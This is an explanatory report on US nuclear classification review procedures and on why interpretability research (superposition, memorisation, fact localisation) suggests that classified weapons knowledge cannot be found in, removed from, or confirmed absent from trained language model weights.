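# Why classification review cannot locate weapons knowledge inside neural network weights

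## What is classification review, and why are model weights now a subject for it?

Classification review is the procedure a government uses to decide whether a document, drawing, data file or computer program reveals information that the law protects. In the United States, material that may contain nuclear weapons information must pass this review before public release. A trained specialist compares what the material reveals with an official list of secrets and marks it accordingly. The method suits material that can be divided into pages, paragraphs, tables and files.

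An AI model trained on classified documents consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, and no specialist can read a secret from them. US defence and nuclear agencies are now preparing to train such models on classified data, so somebody will have to decide how to mark the trained models.

### Restricted Data and the people who recognise it

Most US government secrets are National Security Information. An official decides, under an executive order, that disclosure would do harm, and marks the document. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a separate category for nuclear secrets, Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. The eCFR,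 the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives the working rules in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

The definition covers information on these subjects as soon as it exists, regardless of who produced it or whether an official has seen it. Under the regulation, new information that meets the definition is therefore presumed to be Restricted Data until the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification makes an initial determination. Lawyers call this "born secret". It can apply to people outside government too, but when someone generates the information privately, without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make the decision in writing and cannot delegate it. The secrecy also does not lapse with time, because the automatic declassification dates for National Security Information do not apply to Restricted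 Data.

The three classification levels differ in the harm that officials expect from disclosure. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", Secret if the expected harm is serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage. At each level, the responsible official must be able to identify or describe the harm.

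The regulation also distinguishes information from matter. Information is the facts, data or knowledge themselves, and matter is the medium that holds them, in any form, such as paper, email or a file on a disk. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. A reviewer therefore always examines a piece of matter and has to say which facts are in it.

Classification review relies on a classification guide and a derivative classifier. The guide is a written list of topics, usually for one system or programme, that specifies whether information is classified and, if so, at what level and in what category. The derivative classifier is a subject expert with special training who applies the guide to a particular object. The decision is "derivative" because the classifier follows the guide rather than weighing the harm afresh. Where an object mixes classified and unclassified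 content, the classifier can mark it in portions, which the regulation describes as "reasonably segregable sections", such as paragraphs, phrases and sentences. A weapons code, meaning the simulation program with its inputs and data tables, also has sections that a qualified reader can review one at a time, but it is far from clear that a set of weights does.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

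A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It turns the text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in many successive layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. The rest of the program is short and fairly standard, and two models that differ only in their weights can have quite different abilities.

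Before training, the weights are random and so are the predictions. Training software runs a passage through the model, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the right token more probable. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that helps. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. A sentence about plutonium makes tiny changes to a great many weights rather than being stored in one place, and the next sentence, about gardening, changes many of the same weights.

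*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists about 130 gigabytes as the space needed for one copy of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion weights. That is roughly two bytes per weight, which fits 16-bit storage, although the slide labels the format as 32-bit, which would need twice the space. The whole model would fit on a cheap portable drive.

Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most take existing weights and continue training them on a smaller body of text they choose. This is fine-tuning in the broad sense, though engineers call it "continued pretraining" when the added text is raw documents and reserve "fine-tuning" for training on examples of good answers. Both methods alter weights that already hold everything the model learned before. In Carlson's timings, training the 70-billion-weight model on two passes over 709 million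 tokens took only 12 hours on 64 accelerator chips.

A model can use a document without being trained on it. When a user pastes a classified report into a prompt, or a search system fetches the relevant passages and inserts them (retrieval-augmented generation), the model works from that text and its weights don't change. Once the report is removed, the model can no longer draw on it. The report also keeps its markings, and the search system can refuse to fetch it for someone without the right clearance. Training removes that control, because the model may then answer from what it learned without being given the report. To keep the report's contents from one user, an administrator would have to withhold the model itself.

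### The Pentagon's plan

The American military first used language models for reading. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude came onto the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir supplied the secure software and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud. For some time, Claude was one of the few language models approved for those networks.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The article's opening, available in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, reports that Claude and similar models were already answering questions in classified settings, including questions about targets in Iran. The Decoder summarized the older rule as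 allowing models to read classified data but not learn from it. Under the new plan, training on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would change the models' weights. The Pentagon planned to test the method on unclassified data first.

Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* also describes the proposed safeguards. Training would take place in a data centre cleared for classified projects, the Pentagon would remain sole owner of the data, and company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. These measures guard against outsiders, but Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, saw a danger inside the department, where people sharing the same model may get information from it that their own clearance does not cover. A model trained on documents meant for different readers uses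 the same weights for all of them, whereas a document store can refuse access to individual readers.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, next announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) dates the announcement to 1 May 2026. None of these accounts reports that training on classified data has started.

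Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would mostly be National Security Information. For Restricted Data, the nuclear category, one has to look to the Energy Department.

### Three laboratories and one set of weights

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. Since August 2025, its Los Alamos laboratory has run OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for stockpile research that includes the ageing of plutonium (Defense Daily, *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*). In December 2025 the agency went beyond using models and asked industry what it could offer for training and fine-tuning them in classified settings, and how to combine general-purpose AI with models built on the agency's own data (NNSA, *Transformational AI Capabilities for National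 Security*, request for information, 2025). One stated aim was to shorten the time it takes to develop nuclear weapons.

By then the agency had a prototype of joint training. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, published that same month, describes a year's work by Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore on a shared language model called Chandler. Each laboratory has documents that would be useful to the other two but that it is not free to share. Retrieval does not help, because a system cannot fetch documents it is not allowed to hold. The researchers instead used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own documents. Software then collects the weights from all three, averages them number by number, and sends the averaged set back to every site for another round. The documents stay at their own laboratories,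 and a memorandum of understanding between the three covers the transfer of weights.

In slides from August 2026, Carlson says the purpose is to "share the model without sharing the data", because the data are hard to share "but the knowledge is useful". This is awkward for a classification officer, because the method is useful only if the weights carry knowledge, and knowledge is what the regulation means by information. Averaging complicates review further, since after one round every number in the file is a blend of three laboratories' training and can't be attributed to any one of them.

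The sources disagree about whether any of this involved classified data. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*, a documentation page for the federated-learning software, says the model was trained across "three geographically distributed classified systems". The laboratories' own material suggests otherwise. Carlson names the machines for a set of timed runs as Hops, El Dorado and RZAdams, and LLNL's *RZAdams* confirms that the last of these is a Livermore computer. The prefix "RZ" very probably stands for Restricted Zone, one of the zones into which Livermore divides its computing, because LLNL's *Using El Capitan Systems* lists a sister machine, RZVernal, as the system for that zone. Despite its name, the zone is unclassified. LLNL's published rules allow it to hold export-controlled data and certain sensitive but unclassified nuclear information, but nothing classified. Classified work, up to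 Secret Restricted Data, is done in a physically separate facility.

The timed runs used public research papers from the preprint archive arXiv, split three ways as a benchmark. The project also trained on real laboratory documents, including about 150 million tokens at Sandia in the initial set, but no list of machines accompanies that work. In an abstract for NVIDIA (2025), an online event on the same software, two of the Sandia researchers called the documents "internal scientific documents" that the laboratories face restrictions on sharing. Carlson calls such data proprietary, and neither source describes them as classified. The team also tested how well its training software scaled on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer. According to NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025), El Capitan moved to the "closed side" at the end of March 2025, but a scaling test doesn't require secret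 text, and it may have taken place before the move.

Most likely, the pilot ran on unclassified material, some of it sensitive, and NVIDIA's page is loosely worded, but the laboratories have not said so explicitly.

Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for the project, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need "to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the project's aim as large models for nuclear deterrence work at all three sites, where modernising a weapon takes over a decade. In 2026 the project's leader, Siva Rajamanickam, spoke in public on federated models for "Secure NNSA National Security Data", according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026). Carlson reports that the team is adapting its workflow to models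 of the differential equations behind physical simulation. That work is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme. Rajamanickam's *Genesis Mission Platform and National Security Applications* describes the programme's platform as linking models and data across 17 national laboratories.

Suppose one site trains on Secret documents and the next round of averaging is due to send weights to a machine like RZAdams. Someone has to decide whether those weights are classified before they leave. The Sandia article mentions research into making sure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". That would prevent the model from reciting a document, but it would not settle whether the weights are classified, because the model could still state classified facts in its own words.

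### Find, remove, confirm

The claim that review cannot locate weapons knowledge in weights involves three questions: whether a reviewer can find the knowledge, whether anyone can remove it, and whether a reviewer can confirm that it is absent.

A classifier who finds a secret paragraph in a paper document can black it out and confirm with a second reading that it is gone. With model weights, it might be possible to do some of these things (find the information, remove it, and confirm its absence) but not others. An engineer could conceivably train a skill out of a model without learning where it was, and a model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. Confirming absence also matters for models that were never trained on classified material, since a model trained only on public text might still work out something that fits the definition of Restricted Data. How the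 law would treat such weights is partly unsettled.

Almost all the public evidence on these questions comes from research on hazardous knowledge, which serves as a substitute for Restricted Data. Researchers without a clearance cannot work with Restricted Data or even write a proper test for it, because a list of questions with the correct answers would itself be classified. They study hazardous knowledge instead, meaning information or skill that would help someone make or use a weapon, and take it from published biology, chemistry, computer security and similar fields. It overlaps only partly with Restricted Data. Much hazardous knowledge is in libraries and was never secret, while Restricted Data covers energy production as well as bombs, so some of it may be of little use to a weapon-maker.

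Public hazardous knowledge, which researchers use as a substitute for Restricted Data, appears throughout a model's training text, in many wordings and mixed with ordinary science. Restricted Data would normally enter from known documents at a known stage of training, and a laboratory with good records would at least know which weights had been exposed to them. That could make the classified case easier to manage. But outside researchers can check and attack one another's results on public material, and they have shown that several promising methods fail. A method that fails on public material is unlikely to do better on weapons data. One that succeeds would need testing again inside the classified system, by people who may not be free to publish what they find.

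## How do reviewers find the classified parts of a weapons code?

Reviewers look for classified information in a weapons code by following the same procedure they use for a report or a drawing. They can do this because the code consists of separate files that a specialist can open and understand.

*A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) explains the review procedure to the people who carry it out. The handbook implements *Identifying Classified Information* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2014), the order that governs classification across the department and its contractors.

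### From guide topic to marking

Classifiers first check that they have the authority to review the material. Each holds a written appointment for named subjects, such as nuclear weapon design or gas centrifuges, and must pass anything else to a colleague or to the laboratory's Classification Office. At Los Alamos, classifiers are almost always senior staff who specialise in physical science or engineering. They hold a Q clearance, the higher of the department's two security clearances, and take a test every two years. Sinkula tells them to refuse material they don't understand well enough, even when it falls within their authorised subjects.

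Reviewers need this expertise because a guide describes information in general terms. They have to recognise that a particular drawing, sentence or line of code is "in substance" the same as the information in a guide topic, whatever words or symbols the author used. Sinkula suggests asking how people use the item, what a reader could infer from it in context, and whether it combines with other unclassified information to reveal something classified. An unlabelled number may be harmless in one file but classified in another where the surrounding text shows what it measures.

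If the material includes information that belongs to another agency or a foreign government, the classifier also needs a guide that covers it. When two guide topics fit equally well but give different classification levels, the classifier applies the stricter level until the Classification Office resolves the ambiguity.

A guide may also have no topic for the information. The classifier can't treat a missing topic as permission to release the information, and can't invent a classification either. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the question goes to the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, who has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers the information. If the information is new, the Director has 90 days from receiving the material to report a decision. Until then, holders must protect possible Restricted Data at the Secret level or higher.

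When a topic matches, the classifier assigns a level and category to the whole document, and separately to its title and any abstract. The document takes the highest level and the highest category found anywhere in it, even if they come from different passages. In Sinkula's example, a report containing Secret National Security Information and Confidential Restricted Data becomes Secret Restricted Data, although no single fact in it has that classification. The front page lists the classifier's name and the guide's title and date, so readers can trace the decision. If nothing matches, the classifier still considers weaker controls for sensitive but unclassified information before clearing the document.

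Other people can check a classifier's decisions. Any employee may challenge a classification, and every year each organisation must re-examine a representative sample of its decisions, including documents passed as unclassified, and count the errors. Experts can disagree about a passage because some guide topics are broad, but they can all see the passage in question. The department does not penalise a classifier for a mistaken but reasonable interpretation.

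### Facts that are secret only in combination

Two facts may each be unclassified but make a classified statement when put together, which the department calls classification by association. If the facts are in separate paragraphs and the classifier is marking the document paragraph by paragraph, both paragraphs receive the level of the combined statement. Sinkula warns that this can happen by accident in email, when someone replies to an unclassified message and adds a comment that completes the association.

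Under classification by compilation, a large collection of unclassified items can become classified because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. Unless a guide topic covers the case, only the Director of the Office of Classification can classify a compilation as Restricted Data. No one may mark such a document portion by portion, and it must carry a warning against using it as a source for later classification decisions. The department's Keystone Principle also forbids splitting a secret into parts that are all unclassified.

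A reviewer can still point to the two paragraphs that cause the problem in an association, but a compilation may have no classified paragraph to point to, so the official classifies all of it. Even with paper documents, the procedure therefore sometimes protects a secret without locating it, and then nobody can release the rest of the document by cutting a few passages.

### Removing the classified parts

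Portion marking shows which parts of a document are classified. It is required for documents that contain only National Security Information, but the U.S. Department of Energy order does not require it for documents that contain Restricted Data, even if they also contain National Security Information. A nuclear document may therefore have only an overall marking, and anyone who later wants to release the unclassified parts has to identify the classified parts again.

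Reviewers often have to find the classified parts of a document because a member of the public has requested it. A reviewer goes through the document line by line and puts brackets around the classified portions. The brackets must "unambiguously identify portions", such as a sentence or a column of a chart. On paper, reviewers use erasable pencil so that they can easily resolve differences between a first and a second reading. The brackets must enclose enough text to prevent a reader from reconstructing the classified information from what remains, but must otherwise exclude unclassified text unless it is "inextricably intertwined" with that information.

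Sinkula defines sanitization as physically removing or obliterating the classified information so that the rest is unclassified. A finished classified document needs two reviews before it can be issued in sanitized form, one of them by a derivative declassifier, an official with authority to remove classification. At Los Alamos, only analysts in the Classification Office hold that authority. Another person then compares the sanitized version with the bracketed one to check that every bracketed portion is gone. Under the regulation, only officials authorised by the Energy Department may decide which Restricted Data to remove for public release.

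Most word processors keep traces of deleted text, so a file from which an author has deleted all the classified text stays at its original classification until an approved scrubbing program has processed it. The department's order also describes a cruder method, in which someone cuts the classified portions out of a paper copy, scans what is left and saves the scan as a new file. The new file can contain only what was visible on the cut pages, so nobody has to search it for deleted text.

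Authors can avoid much of this work by keeping classified material apart from the start. The regulation recommends putting Restricted Data in a separate classified addendum when wide readership is important. If an author writes an unclassified version while first creating a document, that version needs only one review, instead of the two required for a document that is already finished and marked.

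### What a weapons code consists of

Weapons codes are usually already divided into separate files. The glossary in the indictment of a Los Alamos scientist, *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico), distinguishes three main kinds. Source code is the instructions that programmers write and can read. An input file describes the particular weapon to simulate. Data files hold tables of values that the program looks up during a calculation.

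A reviewer can ask different questions about each part of a weapons code. An input file may describe a real weapon or an invented test problem, and the same program can run both. Much of the surrounding software is ordinary. The archives in the indictment include unclassified utility programs, an unclassified library for reading data tables, and a complete unclassified program for comparing calculations with test results. Somebody who knew the software could tell these from the Secret files packed with them.

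The laboratory's computers also applied classification to whole files. In the 1990s the Los Alamos storage system gave every file a classification level and kept classified files in a separate partition, or protected section of the network. Staff could bring unclassified files into the secure partition, use them there, and send unclassified results back out. Before moving any file to the open partition, the user had to verify that it contained nothing classified and mark it unclassified. The system acted on the user's label, so it relied on the user's honesty and competence.

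Printed output from a classified computer normally needs its own review, separate from the program's, unless it is a working paper protected at the highest classification level the computer holds. The U.S. Department of Energy order makes an exception for programs verified to produce consistent output. The Classification Officer can classify the fields in that output once, and the decision applies to later printouts until someone adds or changes a field. A program that always fills the same columns could qualify, but a language model probably could not, because it writes new text for each question and has no fixed fields to review.

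Before public release, material from a classified subject area must also go to the Classification Office, except for designated subjects that the laboratory already treats as unclassified. Sinkula notes that software must meet special department requirements before release and receives its own laboratory code number. Derivative classifiers have no authority to review for export controls, the separate rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, so a program they clear as unclassified may still be unsuitable for open publication.

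### The files in the Wen Ho Lee case

The Lee case produced an unusually detailed public list of the contents of a collection of weapons software. In 1999 a federal grand jury charged Lee, who had worked in the Los Alamos weapons design division, with moving classified files to the open partition in 1993 and 1994 and copying many of them to portable tapes. Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts in 2000, and the government dropped the rest.

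The indictment lists 19 archives, each a single file that packs together many smaller ones. It describes 15 as Secret Restricted Data and four as Confidential, although nobody had formally reviewed the files when Lee copied them. For three of the archives, it gives a full count of classified and unclassified contents:

| Archive | Files inside | Unclassified | Classified | Level of the whole archive |
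|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| File 12 | 25 | 22 | 3 Confidential | Confidential |
| File 15 | 55 | 42 | 13 Confidential | Confidential |
| File 17 | 12 | 10 | 1 Confidential, 1 Secret | Secret |

In these three archives, 74 of the 92 files (about 80%) were unclassified. In File 17, one Secret file out of 12 made the whole archive Secret.

To draw up such a list, a reviewer had to unpack the archive and work out what each file was for. In File 15, that meant separating test problems and simulations that contained no nuclear secrets from files that described a class of nuclear device. The reviewer then had to assign a classification level to each classified file. The hardest step was declaring that 74 files contained nothing classified. Because a file has a beginning and an end, a specialist who has read and understood all of it can reasonably say this.

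The indictment's statement that most of the files in these archives were unclassified is fairly credible, because prosecutors had little reason to play down how much of the material was secret. Los Alamos still might not have been able to publish those 74 files, since some might have been subject to export controls or have revealed something sensitive in combination.

For most archives, the indictment from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico describes the kinds of file inside but does not say whether each one is classified. File 19, for example, contained 14 files. The grand jury identified two as Secret data files but did not give the status of the other 12. Even these less precise entries name particular programs, input files and tables as the reason an archive is classified.

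### When the law requires every page to be read

Government agencies hold large numbers of old documents that are due for automatic declassification as National Security Information, and some may contain unmarked nuclear secrets. Congress has decided that sampling these records is not enough. Under a provision in the U.S. Code's *Classified Information* that took effect on 17 October 1998, an agency must check each record page by page before declassifying it. Reviewers look for Restricted Data and for Formerly Restricted Data, a related category that mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons.

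If they find either, the record stays classified until the Secretary of Energy and the head of the agency that holds it decide it is suitable for release. The law also required the government to plan for training reviewers to recognise nuclear secrets, and to state how far it would use automated tools. The present version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10, §6232*, requires the Energy Secretary to report every two years on any nuclear information released by mistake.

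Reading everything is slow. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, published the resulting government plan, *Special Historical Records Review Plan* (1999), with its own introduction. In that introduction, FAS expected that the immediate effect would be to dramatically reduce or end automatic declassification that year.

The law lets agencies skip the page-by-page check for records that they have determined, under criteria set out in the plan, to be "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. This judgement presumably relies on where a record came from and what it is about, since its purpose is to avoid reading every page. So even the strictest review of paper records makes some use of provenance (a record's origins) instead of searching the contents.

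### What the procedure depends on

Reviewers can assess a file of numbers as long as they can learn what each number stands for. One of the files that prosecutors said Lee copied in 1997 was a binary table, unreadable in a text editor, but they still identified it in the indictment as a table of values for one material. Another archive included an index to the variables and data structures in its program. Model weights are also stored as numbers, and their file format shows which layer each number belongs to, but it includes no index of what the numbers mean.

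The classified part must also be separable from the rest. File boundaries provide much of this separation in a weapons code, and within a file a reviewer can usually mark off a routine, a line or a column. Where the secret can't be separated, the department's rule for "inextricably intertwined" text lets the reviewer withhold some harmless material along with it. Little harmless material is lost when this affects only a paragraph, but if everything in a document were intertwined with the secret, the rule would justify withholding all of it.

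The reviewer then needs a guide topic that matches what they have found. Even a reviewer who understands a passage perfectly has no authority to decide its status if no guidance covers it. Guide topics describe facts, designs, materials and processes, so the reviewer must be able to state what a part of the object reveals before looking for a match.

Finally, what remains after removal should still be useful. A report is still readable with a paragraph blacked out, but a program can stop working if someone deletes a routine that other parts call. The Lee archives included two versions of one weapon design code. The version for desktop workstations lacked some of the physics models in the supercomputer version, yet the indictment describes it as usable "as is". This shows that a weapons code can run without whole components, although prosecutors listed the smaller version as Secret too, so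 it is not an example of a code made safe for release. Programmers can find out which components the rest of a program needs by tracing the calls between routines in the source code.

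## Where does a neural network keep what it has learned?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, but the weights do not divide by topic the way a weapons code divides into files. Some facts and memorised passages depend heavily on a few components, which researchers can find and disable. General skills seem to be spread much more widely. A model can also generate claims that appeared in none of its training documents.

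### Neurons and directions

A single weight means little on its own, so researchers mostly study how the weights affect a particular input. In each layer of a language model, attention heads carry information from one word to another, and a feed-forward block then processes the numbers for each word separately. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations, and they change with every word while the weights stay fixed. A neuron is one position in the feed-forward block, and it is active when its number is high.

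If each neuron had one meaning, a reviewer could go through the neurons much as they go through files. Some neurons do have a single clear meaning, but these seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the starting point for most later work on the subject. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

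A network can also represent a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a pattern across several neurons. French text might raise one neuron by 0.6 and another by 0.8. On a graph with one axis per neuron, that pattern is an arrow in the direction (0.6, 0.8). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this a "distributed representation", which may involve anywhere from two neurons to all the neurons in a layer.

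Superposition is the stronger claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The difference matters when an engineer tries to remove a feature. Suppose two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an engineer can rotate the axes to get one feature per axis without losing anything. With more features than neurons, there are too few axes for any rotation to separate all the features.

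### Why features would share neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks whose features they had defined. Each network took a list of feature values x, compressed it into a shorter list h = Wx, and was trained to rebuild x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

A network with two neurons and five features to represent stored more of the features when they occurred less often. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spaced around a circle like the corners of a pentagon.

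Sharing causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a weak signal of another, but this adds little error when features are rare. Shi and colleagues consider one neuron and two features, each present with probability p. A network that stores only one feature has an average error of p. A network that stores both as opposites (+1 and −1) fails only when both are present and cancel out, so its average error is 2p². For features present 1% of the time, sharing reduces the average error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

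By this reasoning, a network would be likely to store a specialised subject in shared neurons if the subject seldom comes up in general training text. A model trained mainly on weapons documents might devote more of its capacity to the subject. The size of the network also matters. In the small models of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow networks left out some features, even though all the features were equally common and important. Wider networks represented more of them, and wide enough networks represented them all.

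### Three features in two neurons

Suppose three features, for text about chess, gardening and cooking, share two neurons. Chess has the direction (1, 0), gardening (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. The next layer measures how strongly a topic is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the topic's direction and adding the results.

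A text about chess alone sets the neurons to (1, 0). The reading for chess is then 1, while gardening and cooking each get −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. All three readings are exactly right. They become less accurate when a text mixes topics. A text about chess and cooking sets the neurons to (0.5, −0.87), which gives a reading of only 0.5 for each of the two. If all three topics are equally present, the arrows cancel and both neurons are at zero, as they are for a text about none of the topics.

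Suppose an engineer wants to remove gardening. The table gives the strength at which each topic is still readable when it appears alone.

| What the engineer removes | Chess | Gardening | Cooking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The first neuron | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| The second neuron | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Gardening's direction | 75% | 0% | 75% |

Switching off the first neuron erases chess and leaves 75% of gardening. Switching off the second leaves 25% of gardening and makes gardening and cooking indistinguishable. Neither neuron alone holds gardening, so erasing it would require switching off both, which would also erase everything else.

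The engineer can do better by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along gardening's direction. This removes gardening completely, but it cuts chess and cooking to 75% each and strengthens the interference between them from −0.5 to −0.75. Their arrows now point in opposite directions, so a text about both chess and cooking, which used to give a reading of 0.5 for each, now gives zero for both.

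The example shows the mechanism but not the size of the effect in real models, which are far larger. Its overlap of 0.5 is the smallest possible for three features in two dimensions. For d features in m dimensions, with directions of equal length, the largest overlap must be at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). With a million features in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the overlaps could in principle be as small as about 0.016. Removing one direction would then reduce any other feature's signal by about 0.02%, which is too little to notice.

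That figure is probably too optimistic for weapons knowledge, which covers many features, all of which an engineer would have to remove. Features are also unlikely to overlap evenly, and those for related subjects may lie closer together. A study by Minegishi and others, described by Shi and colleagues, offers some evidence for this. Fine-tuning on certain narrow kinds of bad data makes a model misbehave generally. The study found that, in five models, the features of such data lay closer to harmful features than did the features of data without this effect.

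All this concerns activations, but a reviewer would receive a file of weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that weights have a similar problem. When features overlap, the connection between two of them mixes a link the network uses with a by-product of the overlap. They consider this a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its response to one prompt, though their evidence is preliminary and comes from toy models.

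### How well this describes large models

Nobody has shown conclusively that large language models work this way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still calls superposition a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, since a simple rotation also produces them, and they sometimes form even when a network has more neurons than it needs. People may also see meaning in neurons too readily. In one experiment, confident descriptions fitted 82% of randomly chosen directions and 80% of real neuron directions.

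Proving that a trained network uses superposition would require listing more features than one of its layers has dimensions and showing that each can be read back accurately. Shi and colleagues found no such measurement for any trained network they surveyed. They also cite one researcher's conclusion that superposition was unnecessary in a forecasting model. Elhage and colleagues had themselves cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

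Other evidence suggests that individual neurons matter less as models grow. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which researchers switched off one neuron that responded to a particular kind of context. Prediction error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may have spread the same information over more neurons, or it may have had a backup. In either case, reviewing neurons one by one would not have revealed much.

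Neurons are poor units for classification review, whether or not superposition explains why features look mixed. The explanation matters more to an engineer who wants to remove something the network has learned. If features only looked mixed because they were rotated relative to the neurons, the engineer could remove one cleanly after finding the right axes.

### Memorised passages

A feature is usually much narrower than a topic in a classification guide, and a model can hold a topic's subject matter in several forms. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, distinguishes between text that a model can repeat word for word, facts, and algorithms (general procedures). A model that has memorised a passage stating a fact has in a sense memorised the fact too, though perhaps only as a string of words.

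Memorisation is the easiest form of learning to test, because a researcher can supply the start of a known text and see whether the model continues it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They used the Pythia models, whose training data are public, and calculated how much each weight had contributed to learning each passage. The contributions were spread across the whole model and peaked in the lower layers.

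They then set the most influential weights to zero. Changing at most about one in 50,000 of the billion-weight model's weights stopped it from reciting any of the sampled passages and made its predictions on other text only slightly worse. In the smaller models, disabling a single attention head was enough. This is strong evidence that word-for-word recall can depend on a very small part of a network.

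It is weaker evidence that the passages themselves were stored there. One head that affects every memorised passage looks more like a general mechanism for recitation than a store for any particular text. Eichin and colleagues did not test whether the disabled models could still state the content in other words, and they describe the effect on other predictions as unclear. They also needed the passages to find the weights. A reviewer who had the secret document could repeat this, but the method doesn't help find a secret that nobody thought to look for.

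Their results also suggest that a network can memorise a document that rarely appears in its training data. Other training constantly overwrote the frequently repeated passages, so they needed repetition to stay memorised. Some passages that occurred five times or fewer also stayed memorised, apparently because later training hardly affected the weights involved.

Other researchers have found memorised text much harder to separate from the rest of a model. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that memorised text is entangled with general language ability, and that earlier studies disagreed about whether it sits in attention heads or feed-forward layers. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), certain words in the opening of a memorised paragraph trigger particular words later on, and the model's ordinary language ability fills the gaps, so the paragraph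 is not encoded in any one place. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that deleting the neurons tied to one passage often affects the recall of others.

### Facts

A model has learned a fact if it can answer questions about it that are worded in many different ways. There is fairly good evidence that much of this recall happens in the early and middle layers. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers changed a specific fact a model had learned by editing feed-forward weights in the middle layers, and others that link multi-step reasoning to the upper layers. It treats this division between layers as a hypothesis to test.

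The most striking case for concentration comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They gave seven models varied prompts about 200 well-known people and places, and looked for the neuron that responded most consistently to each name. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings and other variants of the name.

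To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers multiplied each one's activation by a negative number. Doing this to the Obama neuron lowered a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 names. The researchers also replaced names with an "X" and activated the matching neuron. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely next words in 63% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 2% when they activated another name's neuron.

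Single neurons can therefore control access to a good deal of knowledge, though the effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models. All 200 names were famous, and reversing a neuron is a harsher intervention than switching it off. The neuron seems to identify the person rather than contain the facts, so a reviewer who disabled it would block one route to the facts without necessarily removing them.

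In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied how two models, each with about eight billion weights, retrieve facts. For example, they asked a model for Angela Merkel's mother tongue and, in selected layers, replaced the activations for her name with those from the same question about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's activations from those layers.

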